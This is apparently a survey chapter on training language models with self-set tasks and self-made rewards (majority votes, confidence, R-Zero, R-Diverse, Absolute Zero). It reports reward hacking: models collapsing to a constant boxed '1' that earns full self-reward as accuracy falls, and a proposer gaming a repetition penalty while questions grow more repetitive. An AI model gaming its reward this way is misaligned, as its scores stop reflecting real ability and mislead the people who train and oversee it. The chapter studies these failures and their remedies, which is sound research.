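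Selecting goals for learnability filters out impossible goals well, but it doesn't catch faulty tests, just as measuring learning progress doesn't catch a faulty judge. If a sorting test accepts a list of zeros, an agent can learn to return zeros at least as easily as it can learn to sort, so selecting for learnability could even favour the faulty test.

### Rebuilding websites to get at the database

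A test can only check data it can read, and outsiders can't read a real website's database. In *Safe and Scalable Web Agent Learning via Recreated Websites*, Chae, Park and Ritter (2026) get around this with VeriEnv, a system in which a coding agent based on GPT-5.2 works from screenshots of a website to build a working copy with its own database. Each copy takes about 84 minutes to build and costs $3.60. The researchers generated 7,400 tasks for 149 recreated sites.

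Each task comes with a validation program. For example, the task may be to sort apartments in Columbus, Ohio, by price and report the name and price of the first one. The program finds the answer in the database through an interface that the agent can't use. If the program runs successfully, its result becomes the answer that the agent must give.

Four graduate students audited a sample of 30 instances, with two students checking each one. 90% of the tasks could be carried out as described, but only 76% of the judges correctly determined whether the agent had completed the task. With a sample this small, the true share of correct judges could plausibly be anywhere from about 58% to 88%. Most of the errors occurred because resetting the database filled the site with different random data, while the test still checked for the old answer. Chae and colleagues say that running the validation programs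 again reliably detects and fixes these errors.

LMA3's language-model judge was wrong only about 9% of the time, on much simpler kitchen tasks. The two figures aren't directly comparable, but they show that a deterministic test isn't necessarily more accurate than a model's judgment. Errors in code are easier to trace and fix, however.

Language-model judges also made mistakes on web tasks. Chae and colleagues describe an agent that never reached the intended recipe page, but the judge could still pass the agent because its answer contained information that looked relevant.

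Despite the faulty tests, training on the recreated sites helped. On WebArena-Lite, whose websites weren't among the training sites, success rose from 7.9% to 13.9% for one small model and from 3.0% to 12.7% for another.

### Correct answers to pointless questions

*Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) avoids most of these problems by using tasks whose answers a computer can calculate. A single model acts as both proposer and solver. The proposer writes a short program and an input, and the computer runs the program to get the output. The solver then sees two of these three pieces and has to work out the third. Depending on the task, it predicts the output, finds an input that produces the output, or uses a short description and several pairs of inputs and outputs to write a program that fits them.

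Before accepting a program, the system checks that it runs without errors, doesn't use certain risky software packages, and gives the same output twice. If the solver is then asked what the program returns, running the program is an almost indisputable test of the answer. The proposer doesn't have to write a separate test that might not match the instruction.

None of these checks measures whether the task is worth solving. The system started from a program that simply returns its input, which passes them all. To encourage better tasks, Zhao and colleagues reward the proposer according to the solver's success rate $s$:

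$$r_{\text{propose}}=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } s=0 \text{ or } s=1,\\ 1-s & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The proposer earns nothing for tasks that the solver always or never solves, and the most for tasks it solves only occasionally. But a task can be difficult without teaching anything useful. Suppose a program scrambles a long string by arbitrary rules, and the solver predicts the output correctly once in eight attempts. The proposer earns 0.875 for that program, but would earn only 0.5 for one that illustrates a widely useful method and whose output the solver predicts correctly half the time.

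Even though every program here is deterministic, luck can also make a task look learnable, as with the coin flip among the five invented goals. If a program returns whether the result of a very long calculation is even, a solver that can't do the calculation will still guess correctly about half the time, and the proposer will earn about 0.5.

Zhao and colleagues found some degenerate tasks. When they required some new programs to build on earlier ones, the model often wrote programs that only returned an earlier program's result, which added no difficulty. Other programs contained variables that revealed the answer. Performance fell when the researchers removed these variables, so they left them in. They suggest that the solver may still benefit from reasoning through a task when the answer is visible. Extra rewards for more complex or more varied programs made no significant difference.

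OMNI-EPIC uses a language model to discard tasks that it classifies as uninteresting, such as kicking a ball into a goal at slightly different positions. This may remove some pointless tasks, but it again relies on a model's judgment, which the coded tests were meant to replace.

The best evidence that Absolute Zero's tasks were worth solving is the model's improvement on benchmarks it was not trained on. Training raised the average score of the model Qwen2.5-7B across coding and mathematics from 39.8% to 46.8%. Its mathematics score rose from 27.5% to 38.4%, even though it had practised only on programs. When the researchers trained only the solver and gave the proposer no reward for its choice of tasks, the average still reached 45.4%. Most of the gain therefore came from practice with reliable answers, and teaching the model which tasks to set added only 1.4 percentage points.

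## Training on rewards the model gives its own answers

Absolute Zero can rely on its answers because a computer runs every program that the proposer writes. Most questions can't be settled by running a program, and many of those have no written answer. A language model can still practise on these questions if it supplies the reward itself.

Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, distinguish the source of a model's tasks from the source of its rewards. In most experiments with self-made rewards, people supply the tasks, typically maths problems with the answers removed, and the model judges its own answers. In some systems, the model writes the questions too. When people supply the tasks, the model can't raise its score by setting itself easier goals, so if the score rises while accuracy falls, the reward is at fault.

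### Grades, votes and confidence

Let $x$ be a question and $y$ the model's response, which contains some reasoning and a final answer $a(y)$. The most direct self-made reward is a grade. The model reads its own response and returns a score,

$$r_{\text{grade}}(x,y)=J_\theta(x,y),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters. This approach goes back to *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), in which Yuan, Pang and colleagues trained a model on its judgements of its own responses. A grade can cover tasks that have no single correct answer, such as writing an essay. But the same parameters produce the response and the grade, so an update that changes how the model writes may also change how it grades. LMA3's judge at least stayed the same throughout training.

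A second reward comes from a vote. The model answers the same question $n$ times, and each response earns 1 if it agrees with the most common answer:

$$r_{\text{vote}}(x,y_i)=\mathbf{1}\big[a(y_i)=\hat a\big],\qquad \hat a=\arg\max_a\sum_{j=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\big[a(y_j)=a\big].$$

The winning answer $\hat a$ is a pseudo-label, which training treats as correct only because the model gives it most often. The model's self-scored success is its average reward, which is the share of responses that agree with the majority.

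The third reward is confidence. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026), He, Zuo and colleagues collect several ways to turn these probabilities into a reward, including

$$r_{\text{entropy}}=-\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}H(\pi_t),\qquad r_{\text{certainty}}=\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}D_{\mathrm{KL}}(U\,\|\,\pi_t),\qquad r_{\text{prob}}=\prod_{t=1}^{|y|}\pi_t(y_t).$$

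Here $\pi_t$ is the model's distribution over the next token, $H$ is its entropy, and $U$ is the uniform distribution over all tokens. The first reward is highest when the model puts all its probability on one token. The second grows as the distribution moves away from uniform, and the third is the probability of the whole response.

Each of these has a loophole. A phrase the model keeps repeating becomes very easy to predict, so repetition raises the two averages without improving the maths. The product favours short responses. If the model gives every token a probability of 99%, a 10-token response scores 0.90 and a 100-token response scores only 0.37.

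Votes and confidence are easier to study than grades because researchers can apply them to problems with one correct answer, hide that answer from the model, and check the model against it afterwards.

### Early gains, then the same answer to everything

A model can learn from a vote among its own responses because the most common answer is often right when a single response is wrong. Suppose the model gives the right answer 40% of the time and spreads the rest evenly over six wrong answers. With 32 responses, the right answer will win the vote well over 90% of the time. Training on the winner then teaches the model to give in one attempt the answer it previously needed a vote to find reliably.

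In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025), Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in maths, on rewards based on its own answers. Each training step used 16 questions, with 32 responses to each. A response gets a reward of 1 if it gives the most common answer to its question, and 0 otherwise. Suppose 14 of the 32 responses give the same wrong answer, 13 give the right one and 5 give others. Training subtracts the average reward of the other 31 responses from each response's reward. The 14 matching wrong responses each get an advantage of $1-13/31\approx 0.58$, and the 13 right ones each get $0-14/31\approx -0.45$. The update therefore makes the wrong answer more likely and the right one less likely.

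The researchers used three sets of training problems: about 12,000 from the MATH dataset, 919 from past papers of the AIME (an American maths competition), and 17,398 harder problems from the DAPO collection. They measured accuracy on three other sets of competition problems. For comparison, they trained a second copy of the model with the true answers.

At first the two copies improved at about the same rate. On MATH and AIME, the self-trained copy reached essentially the same peak accuracy as the copy trained with true answers. The self-trained copy's peak was about double the original model's accuracy for all three training sets.

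On DAPO, the self-trained model's accuracy peaked after about 400 to 600 steps, at 75% of what the copy trained with true answers finally reached. Its accuracy then fell, while the other copy kept improving slowly. When the fall began, the reward the self-trained model gave itself suddenly rose, and so did a measure of how far it had moved from the original model. After 1,200 steps, it answered every question with incoherent text followed by a boxed 1.

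Accuracy also collapsed on MATH after more than two full passes through the dataset. A larger model, Qwen3-14B-Base, also collapsed on DAPO, but it remained stable on MATH and had mixed results on AIME.

### Why a constant answer gets full marks

When the reward comes from a majority vote, a response can earn a reward of at most 1. A model that answers "1" to every question always earns this maximum, because all 32 responses agree. Like the closed fridge in the kitchen, this is a degenerate solution that no real success can outscore. If the reward were based on the true answers, the same model would score only on questions whose answer is 1.

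A model that gave a different, consistent answer to each question would also earn the full reward, and if those answers were right it would be an excellent model. The reward doesn't distinguish this model from one that gives the same answer to every question, so the outcome depends on which behavior is easier to learn. Shafayat and colleagues suggest that on hard problems, consistency is easier to learn than correct solutions. A constant answer also carries over to new questions, whereas correct solutions have to be worked out one by one.

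Their experiments with a small dataset fit this explanation. When they trained the model on the 30 problems of AIME 2024, it soon settled on one answer per problem, its reward approached the maximum, and its accuracy stayed high. Once all the responses to a question agree, the model learns nothing more from them. A large dataset keeps supplying questions on which the responses disagree, so training keeps pushing the model to be more consistent.

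The training included a penalty for moving away from the original model, but its weight of 0.001 was too small to prevent the collapse.

### Three rounds of feedback

In an invented example of how a small lead can grow, a model gives one wrong answer to a question 45% of the time, the right answer 40% of the time, and other answers 15% of the time. Each round of training multiplies the weight of the most common answer by $e\approx 2.72$ and then rescales the weights to add up to 100%.

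| | Wrong answer | Right answer | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 45% | 40% | 15% |
| After round 1 | 69% | 23% | 8% |
| After round 2 | 86% | 10% | 4% |
| After round 3 | 94% | 4% | 2% |

The factor $e$ comes from a standard formula. If training maximises the expected reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the previous model, the best new distribution is

$$p_{\text{new}}(a)\propto p_{\text{old}}(a)\,e^{r(a)/\beta}.$$

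The example sets $\beta=1$. Real training takes much smaller steps, so it would need more rounds, but the odds of the wrong answer against the right one would still rise by a constant factor each round.

In this example, self-scored success rises from 45% to 94% while true success falls from 40% to 4%. If the right answer had been the one that started at 45%, true success would have risen to 94%. He et al. call this effect sharpening, and show that all the vote and confidence rewards they analyse push a model towards a more concentrated version of its initial preferences. This helps when the model's confidence correlates with correctness and does damage when it doesn't.

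*Co-RL* (2026) proves a simple version of this for a question with two possible answers. If $p$ is the probability of the right answer, it changes according to

$$\dot p=\eta\,p(1-p)\,G(p),$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $G(p)$ is positive above $p=\tfrac12$ and negative below it. At exactly one half the model is balanced, but the slightest push in either direction grows. With more than two answers, the right one doesn't need half the probability, only more than any other.

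### The part that luck plays

The example assumes that the answer with the highest probability always wins the vote. But with 32 responses, the right answer, at 40%, would beat the wrong one, at 45%, about 38% of the time. If that happened in the first round, the right answer would rise to 64% and the wrong one would fall to 27%, and the right answer would probably go on to win.

Hwang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *The Race Is Decided Early!*, worked out how often such upsets happen. They studied multiple-choice questions, where the answer is a single token, and treated training as a race between the two leading answers. Let $\zeta_0$ be the initial gap between them on the scale of the model's logits, the raw scores it converts into probabilities, and let $\eta$ be the size of the training steps. If each answer's score can move independently, then for small steps

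$$P(\text{runner-up wins})\approx 1-\Phi\!\left(\frac{\zeta_0}{\bar\sigma\sqrt{\eta}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and $\bar\sigma$ measures the accumulated noise of the votes. Making the steps four times smaller has the same effect as doubling the lead. Smaller steps therefore help the initial favourite, because more votes take place before the race is decided, so luck averages out. That is good news only if the favourite is right.

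In a neural network, the scores do not move independently, because they depend on the same parameters. When training makes the less popular answers even less likely, it may also make one of the two leading answers less likely. To account for this, Hwang and colleagues measured how the scores were linked before training began. They made predictions in advance for three models, and these did better than a statistical model fitted to the actual outcomes.

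They counted a question as decided when one answer reached 95%. Among 1,792 decided questions in the runs they continued for 300 steps, no other answer overtook the winner. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the early period when the right answer survives only as a minority. According to Hwang and colleagues, that paper found that a wrong majority was nearly irreversible after this period. A remedy therefore has to act early.

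### How common is collapse?

He et al. found the same rise and fall with every vote and confidence reward they tested. The methods collapsed at different times, and the timing depended more on the model's initial preferences than on engineering choices. Training on small datasets, however, avoided collapse even when the model initially preferred the wrong answer to every question.

*Co-rewarding* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes two kinds of collapse. Models trained on confidence may concentrate on a few tokens and produce repetitive strings, as one would expect from the formulas, while models trained on votes may converge on a consistent wrong answer.

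Results also depend on the model family and the subject. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), Rahman, Shen and colleagues compared Qwen and Llama models on maths, science and graph puzzles under three kinds of weak supervision: very few examples, partly wrong labels, and self-made rewards. Under all three, Qwen models improved on new maths and science problems but failed on the graph puzzles, which rarely appear in their pretraining data. Llama models failed to generalise in any of the subjects.

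The researchers trace the difference to how quickly a model reaches its maximum training reward. When trained on only eight maths problems, with rewards based on the true answers, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B took 302 steps to reach the maximum and gained 29.7 percentage points on the MATH-500 benchmark, while Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct took 55 steps and gained 10.8 points. Rahman and colleagues conclude that the Llama model had mostly memorised the answers, since its reasoning often didn't support them. A fast-rising reward can be a bad sign even when the reward is accurate.

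The researchers fixed this failure in a Llama base model by giving it more maths pretraining and then training it on worked examples of reasoning. The model then generalised under all three kinds of weak supervision. Training it on final solutions without the reasoning didn't work. This suggests that self-made rewards mainly help models that already have some ability in the subject.

### When wrong votes still help

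Training a model on its own majority votes can correct some questions on which the majority was wrong, which suggests that it does more than sharpen what the model already prefers. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, trained Qwen3-4B-Base this way and tested it on 134 hard problems not used in training. The original model's majority answer was wrong on 66 of them. After 20 training steps, the majority answer was right on 13 of those, about three times as many as chance variation between samples would produce. Only 4.4% of the majorities that had been right became wrong.

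Their explanation is that the model learns from many questions at once. Each training step adds up the updates for a batch of questions, 256 in this experiment, and applies the total to one set of parameters. In the batches they measured, a question's own update accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that question, and the updates for other questions accounted for the rest. A wrong pseudo-label therefore had little effect even on its own question.

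What matters is whether the errors add up. A hundred errors of equal size that point in unrelated directions have a combined length of about 10, because most of them cancel. A hundred that point in the same direction have a combined length of 100. Wilson and colleagues express this by splitting the update from majority votes into two parts,

$$G_{\text{vote}}=(1-\beta)\,G_{\text{true}}+E_\perp,$$

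where $G_{\text{true}}$ is the update that the true answers would give and $E_\perp$ is the part that points elsewhere. A positive $\beta$ (unrelated to the one in the three-round example) makes the useful step shorter, which only slows learning. The second part can send the model in the wrong direction. Errors in unrelated directions grow with the square root of the batch size, while the useful part grows in proportion to it, so in a large enough batch the useful part wins.

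They tested this by giving the same responses different rewards and comparing the resulting updates with the true one. In the table, 1 means the same direction, 0 an unrelated direction and −1 the opposite direction. Estimates can slightly exceed 1 because of sampling error.

| Reward | Responses with the wrong reward | Agreement with the true update |
|---|---|---|
| True answers, random errors | 20% | 1.01 |
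| True answers, errors that depend on length | 20% | 0.29 |
| True answers, errors that depend on length | 31% | −0.13 |
| Majority vote | 7.5% | 1.00 |
| A separately trained reward model | – | 0.98 |
| Confidence (self-certainty) | – | 0.90 |

The second and third rows use the same rule, which marks the longest correct responses as wrong and the shortest incorrect ones as right. This teaches the model to write less, whatever the question. Random errors at the same rate don't change the direction of training. Designers can therefore infer little from a judge's error rate about the harm it does in training unless they also know whether its errors follow a pattern.

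The vote's errors were about as unrelated to one another as a random reward's. Confidence did worse because it favours the same kind of response on every question.

These results are for single updates, but a run consists of many. On the full set of 500 test problems, majority-vote accuracy rose from 74.7% to 77.2% after 20 steps of training on votes, and to 84.5% after 20 steps of training on true answers. In the run trained on votes, the gap between the model's reward and its accuracy on the training questions grew from 9 to 15 percentage points, while in the run trained on true answers it stayed at 9 or 10.

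The runs were also short, at 26 steps of 256 questions, or 6,656 questions in all. Shafayat and colleagues' model peaked on DAPO after 6,400 to 9,600 questions, so Wilson and colleagues may have stopped at about the point where a decline could begin. They also made far fewer updates than Shafayat and colleagues. They noted that their model's output became sharply more random after step 15, but didn't analyse the change.

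The two sets of results are therefore compatible. Errors may cancel while they are specific to each question, and stop cancelling when the model develops a habit that produces the same error across questions. One such habit is answering "1" to hard questions, because each time "1" wins the vote, training makes the model more likely to give that answer again. This would also explain why the model collapsed on DAPO although it had seen few of the questions more than once. A wrong pseudo-label for one question had little chance to reinforce itself, but a shared habit could grow with each new batch.

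The three-round example instead fits a model that returns to the same question repeatedly. This is common in test-time training, where a model practises on the questions it has to answer. Each vote slightly changes the model's answers to that question, and these changes can build up over many rounds. Wilson and colleagues themselves expect self-made labels to fail when a model revisits questions until its errors accumulate, and in subjects with widespread misconceptions.

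### Stopping early and choosing easier questions

The simplest remedy is to stop training before the decline. Shafayat and colleagues set aside 1% of DAPO, about 174 problems, with their true answers. Accuracy on these problems peaked at nearly the same step as accuracy on the other test sets, so they were enough to find a good stopping point. This works because the held-out answers are an outside check that the model can't influence. The method then needs some human labels, though very few.

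Stopping training early preserves the model's peak accuracy but doesn't raise it, and on DAPO that peak is only 75% of what the model would eventually have reached with true answers. Without labels, designers could watch for the sudden rise in self-reward, but accuracy may already be falling by the time it appears.

Easier questions delay collapse. Shafayat and colleagues trained a model on only the third of DAPO's questions on which the original model's answers agreed most, which can be selected without knowing the true answers. The model trained for three rounds without collapsing and reached about the same accuracy as a model trained with true answers on all of DAPO. They also tried the third that the original model most often got right, which can only be selected using the true answers. The self-reward quickly settled at around 0.9, which probably left the model little to learn from and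 so little pressure to find a shortcut. The researchers caution that collapse is still possible with more training.

Selecting questions by agreement makes those the model consistently gets wrong look easy, so the method probably works best for a model that is already good at the subject.

### Labels from an older or slower model

Another remedy is to take the votes from a model that doesn't change. Shafayat and colleagues took a single majority vote among the original Qwen model's answers to each question, then used the winning answers as fixed labels for training. Training became much more stable, and accuracy was similar to that of ordinary self-training. The model can no longer earn full reward by giving the same answer to every question, because its behavior doesn't affect the labels. However, any label that the original majority got wrong stays wrong throughout training.

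Wilson and colleagues found that frozen labels, which come from the original model, mainly slowed learning. At step 20 of their run, these labels were nearly as accurate as fresh ones (33% of majorities correct, against 35%). But an update based on the frozen labels contained only 63% of the useful step, compared with 98% for fresh labels. The frozen labels sent the model only slightly further off course. Freezing labels thus seems to make training more stable but slower.

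Zhang and colleagues tried a compromise in which a teacher model slowly follows the student. After each step $k$, the teacher's parameters $\tilde\theta$ move a little way towards the student's parameters $\theta$:

$$\tilde\theta_k=\alpha_k\,\tilde\theta_{k-1}+(1-\alpha_k)\,\theta_k.$$

The teacher answers each question several times, and its majority answer becomes the student's pseudo-label. If $\alpha$ were fixed at 0.99, the teacher would take about 69 steps to move halfway toward the student after a sudden change in the student. In practice $\alpha$ increases during training, so the teacher follows the student quickly at first and then more slowly.

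A student that suddenly answers "1" to everything will therefore lose reward, since the teacher still gives other answers. This makes the shortcut harder to reach, but if the student drifts towards "1" slowly, the teacher can drift with it, and once both answer "1", the student gets full reward again.

### Asking the question another way

Zhang and colleagues' other method paraphrases each question, and the model answers both versions several times. The majority answer to the paraphrase becomes the pseudo-label for the original, and vice versa. An answer that depends on a quirk of one version's wording will tend not to match the pseudo-label, because the other version doesn't share the quirk.

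This does not protect against a constant answer, which is the same for both versions. It also does not help when the model has the same misconception under every phrasing of the question. The rewriting can also fail by changing the question's meaning, so that the two versions have different correct answers.

The table shows accuracy for Qwen3-8B-Base after training on the MATH problems. GSM8K contains school-level word problems, and AMC and AIME 2024 contain competition problems.

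| Reward | MATH-500 | GSM8K | AMC | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 72.4% | 27.8% | 20.9% | 3.8% |
| True answers | 82.6% | 87.3% | 54.2% | 17.2% |
| Confidence (self-certainty) | 80.2% | 80.7% | 50.8% | 15.7% |
| Majority vote | 79.8% | 89.8% | 49.1% | 15.8% |
| Rewritten questions | 81.2% | 93.7% | 51.2% | 15.1% |
| Slow teacher | 80.8% | 92.4% | 53.5% | 14.5% |
| Both | 81.4% | 91.0% | 54.1% | 13.3% |

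Both methods and their combination beat plain majority voting on the first three tests and did worse on AIME 2024. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so even the largest deficit is less than one problem. The gains on the other tests are also modest, between 1 and 5 percentage points. Zhang and colleagues' stronger claim is that training with their methods stayed stable, while training on other self-made rewards frequently collapsed.

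Much of the jump on GSM8K, from 28% to around 90%, may come from the model learning to present its answers in the expected form. The model probably knew school-level maths beforehand, since it already solved 72% of the harder MATH-500 problems. Self-made rewards can teach this formatting quite well, which makes early gains look more like better reasoning than they are.

### Checking the working with a program

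The remedies so far still take every label from the model's own answers. Liao, Röhrich and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, bring in evidence from a calculation. A language model acts as the verifier. It turns the reasoning in each response into a short Python program, runs the program and compares the result with the response's final answer. If they match, the response counts as verified and gets extra weight in the vote:

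$$\hat a=\arg\max_a\sum_{i=1}^{n}w_i\,\mathbf{1}\big[a(y_i)=a\big],\qquad w_i=\begin{cases}\omega & \text{if verified},\\ 1 & \text{otherwise}.\end{cases}$$

In the earlier example, 14 of the 32 responses give one wrong answer and 13 give the right one. If a verified response counts as five votes, and the check verifies four of the right responses and one of the wrong ones, the right answer now gets $9+4\times 5=29$ votes and the wrong one gets $13+5=18$. Even a check that verifies few responses can change the winner, as long as it verifies right answers more often than wrong ones.

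Liao and colleagues compared this with plain majority voting in test-time training, where the models trained on the benchmark questions without seeing the answers. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B scored 20.8% on AIME 2024, compared with 15.8% with plain voting. On MATH-500, it scored 74.6%, compared with 73.0%, a difference well within the variation between runs. The other four models also improved on all three benchmarks, by about 1 to 4 percentage points. The gains were largest on the hardest problems, where wrong majorities are most common.

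Only this remedy directly targets the constant answer. If a response ends in "1" but the program prints 12, the response gets no extra weight. But an unverified response still counts as an ordinary vote, so if all 32 responses end in "1" and none passes the check, "1" still wins. A stricter version could skip questions on which no response passes.

The program also repeats mistakes in the reasoning it checks. If a response misreads "at least three" as "exactly three" and then calculates correctly, a program based on that reasoning will confirm the wrong answer. Running the code gives reliable evidence about the arithmetic, but not about whether the verifier chose the right calculation.

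## Loss of variety when one model sets tasks for another

In most of the experiments with votes, people wrote the questions. In *R-Zero*, Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025) had the model write them as well. Two copies of a language model start with the same parameters. One copy, the proposer, writes maths questions, and the other, the solver, answers them and trains on its own majority votes. In Absolute Zero, Zhao and colleagues could check each answer by running a program, but R-Zero has neither a program nor an answer key. It also rewards the proposer for questions that split the solver's answers, where a majority vote is least reliable.

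Over time, the proposer's questions narrow to a few recurring kinds, even though it still writes thousands of them. This narrowing is called goal-space collapse.

### How R-Zero rewards a question

Each iteration of R-Zero has three stages:

1. The proposer trains for five steps while the solver stays fixed. The solver answers each new question ten times, and the proposer's reward depends on how far those answers agree.
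2. The proposer writes 8,000 questions. The solver answers each of them ten times, and the system keeps the questions on which three to seven answers match the most common one.
3. The solver trains on these questions for 15 steps, with the most common answer as the pseudo-label.

Let $s$ now stand for the share of the solver's answers that fall in the largest agreeing group. The proposer's reward is

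$$r=\max\!\left(0,\;2\min(s,1-s)-\frac{|C|}{B}\right).$$

The first term peaks at 1 when exactly half of the answers agree. The second term penalizes repetition. The system groups questions that share many word sequences, as measured by BLEU, a metric from machine translation. $|C|$ is the size of the question's group and $B$ is the number of questions in the batch. Later papers leave out the factor of 2, so their first term peaks at 0.5.

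Huang and colleagues justify the target of one half with a theoretical result. If a solver earns a pass-or-fail reward with probability $p$, the distance between its current policy and the best one is at least proportional to $p(1-p)$, which is largest at $p=\tfrac12$. But the best policy here is the one that earns the most reward, and R-Zero rewards matching the majority answer. The result therefore doesn't show that moving towards that policy would make the solver better at maths.

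### Ten answers to a question

Four invented questions show what the reward favours. The table leaves out the repetition penalty.

| Question | The solver's ten answers | $s$ | Reward | Kept for training? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound and easy | Nine agree, one differs | 0.9 | 0.2 | No |
| Sound and hard | Five are right, five are wrong in different ways | 0.5 | 1.0 | Yes |
| Ambiguous | Five give one answer, five give another | 0.5 | 1.0 | Yes |
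| Meaningless | All ten differ | 0.1 | 0.2 | No |

The ambiguous question might be "How many whole numbers are there between 5 and 15?" The answer is 9 if the endpoints don't count and 11 if they do. The proposer's reward for this question is five times its reward for the sound, easy one (0.5 against 0.1 without the factor of 2). The reward is the same as for the hard question, because it depends only on $s$, which is the same for both. The ambiguous question is a degenerate goal, like the coin flip among the five invented goals, and the solver can at best learn to guess which reading the majority will prefer.

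R-Zero's filter discards questions so unclear that every answer is different, which Huang and colleagues describe as an implicit form of quality control. Without the filter, the solver's average on maths tests fell from 49.1% to 47.4%. The filter also gives some protection against the constant answer that ended long runs of majority-vote training, because it drops a question from the next training set once eight of its ten answers are "1". However, a question with two reasonable readings easily passes the filter.

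### Falling label accuracy

R-Zero worked well at first. Three iterations raised the average maths score of Qwen3-4B-Base, a 4-billion-parameter model, from 42.6% to 49.1%. With an untrained proposer, the solver reached only 45.0%, so more than half of the gain came from training the proposer. For an 8-billion-parameter model, training the proposer contributed about a third of the gain.

Meanwhile, the pseudo-labels became less accurate. Huang and colleagues checked them against answers from two stronger models, GPT-4o and Gemini. They also tried using a single model for both roles.

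| | Iteration 1 | Iteration 2 | Iteration 3 | Iteration 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct labels, according to GPT-4o | 79% | 69% | 63% | – |
| Correct labels, according to Gemini | 71% | 56% | 49% | 42% |
| Solver's maths average | 48.1% | 48.4% | 49.1% | 46.5% |
| Correct labels, one model in both roles | 63% | 47% | 33% | 34% |
| Maths average, one model in both roles | 47.3% | 47.0% | 45.6% | 43.9% |

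The reward can be expected to lower the accuracy of the pseudo-labels somewhat. If agreement were a fair guide to accuracy, a question on which five of the ten answers agree would have a correct pseudo-label about half the time. The labels were initially more accurate than that, but the reward trains the proposer to produce questions with exactly this level of agreement.

Huang and colleagues attribute the decline to harder questions. Using GPT-4o's answers as the key, they found that the solver from the first iteration got 59% of that iteration's questions right but only 47% of the third iteration's. Ambiguous questions would also lower the score, because GPT-4o has to pick one reading and the solver loses marks for picking another. The test therefore can't show how much of the added difficulty came from harder maths and how much from badly written questions.

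Something other than wrong labels may be the main reason for the solver's eventual decline. A model with 0.6 billion parameters began to get worse after the first iteration, when 71% of its labels were correct, while the 4-billion-parameter model was still improving when only 49% of its labels were correct. Huang and colleagues suggest that training only on self-made data may also reduce variety and amplify a model's biases. Wrong labels and reduced variety could reinforce each other. In the experiments by Wilson and colleagues, wrong votes did little damage as long as their errors were unrelated. If a proposer keeps setting the same kind of question, the solver will probably keep making the same kind of mistake, and the errors will add up.

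### A penalty that falls while repetition rises

Removing R-Zero's repetition penalty lowered the 4-billion-parameter model's maths average from 49.1% to 45.8%. But Li, He and colleagues (2026) found in *R-Diverse* that the penalty fell steadily during training while the questions became more repetitive, both within each iteration and from one iteration to the next. The share of new questions that GPT-4o classed as repeats of earlier ones rose from 71% to 84%. This is reward hacking, because the proposer reduced the measured repetition without making its questions less repetitive.

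Li and colleagues identify two causes. One is that the penalty applies only within the current batch. If a question earned a high reward in the second iteration, the proposer can write it again in the third without penalty, provided it doesn't write too many copies in one batch.

BLEU compares the wording of questions, whereas the solver learns from the reasoning. Suppose 32 of the 128 questions in a batch are near-copies of a puzzle that gives the total number of heads and legs and asks how many chickens and rabbits there are. Each copy loses $32/128=0.25$. If the proposer rewrites them as 32 different stories, about cars and bicycles, coins and notes, and so on, each one may form its own group and lose less than 0.01, but the solver still sets up the same pair of equations 32 times.

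R-Diverse has a remedy for each cause. To compare reasoning, it uses a separate model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, to turn every question into a short Python program that would solve it, with neutral variables in place of apples and rabbits. Another model converts each program into a list of numbers, called a vector, and gives similar programs similar vectors. The cosine between two vectors measures how similar the questions are, and a value of 1 means the vectors point in the same direction.

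To cover the past, R-Diverse stores the vectors of earlier questions in a memory $M$ and subtracts a second penalty from the proposer's reward:

$$P=\tfrac12\Big[\max_{e\in M}\cos(v,e)-0.5\Big]_+ +\tfrac12\Big[\operatorname*{mean}_{e\in M}\cos(v,e)-0.25\Big]_+ .$$

Here $v$ is the new question's vector, and $[\cdot]_+$ replaces negative values with 0. The first term penalises a close match with any one earlier question, and the second penalises a high average similarity to all earlier questions. If the closest match is 0.9 and the average similarity is 0.35, the penalty is $0.20+0.05=0.25$. R-Diverse leaves out the factor of 2, so the largest reward a question can earn is 0.5, and this penalty is half of that. Old questions make up 30% of the solver's training set so that it doesn't forget earlier skills.

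The table shows average scores on seven maths tests.

| | Before training | R-Zero, iteration 3 | R-Zero, iteration 5 | R-Diverse, iteration 3 | R-Diverse, iteration 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters | 42.6% | 49.1% | 42.9% | 50.7% | 52.6% |
| 8 billion parameters | 49.2% | 54.7% | 53.1% | 55.4% | 56.5% |

By the fifth iteration, the smaller R-Zero model had lost nearly everything it had gained. This decline accounted for most of R-Diverse's 9.7-percentage-point lead at that point. After three iterations, R-Diverse led by only 1.6 points with the smaller model and 0.7 points with the larger one, so it mainly prevents a later decline. Both remedies contributed: the smaller model's final score was 49.6% without the memory penalty and 50.5% with the old comparison of wording.

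The proposer trained to reduce the similarity of these program vectors, so lower similarity alone would be weak evidence of greater variety. GPT-4o's judgements are better evidence because the proposer didn't train on them. Under R-Diverse, the share of new questions that repeated old ones fell from 59% to 53%. That is far below R-Zero's 84%, but still more than half.

Neither remedy checks whether a question makes sense. A penalty on similarity can favor a badly written question because it differs from all earlier ones, just as Skew-Fit favors television static.

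### Why the stall comes early and stays hidden

In *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution*, Dineen, RRV and colleagues (2026) trained pairs of models for five iterations to find out when variety disappears. They used a version of R-Zero in which the solver trained on the proposer's answer to each question instead of on a majority vote. Nearly all of the collapse happened between the first and second iterations, when most of the questions became too easy. Their "mean difficulty" score, which despite its name evidently measures how far the solver's answers agree, rose from 0.50 to 0.86 for the smaller model and from 0.71 to 0.92 for the larger one.

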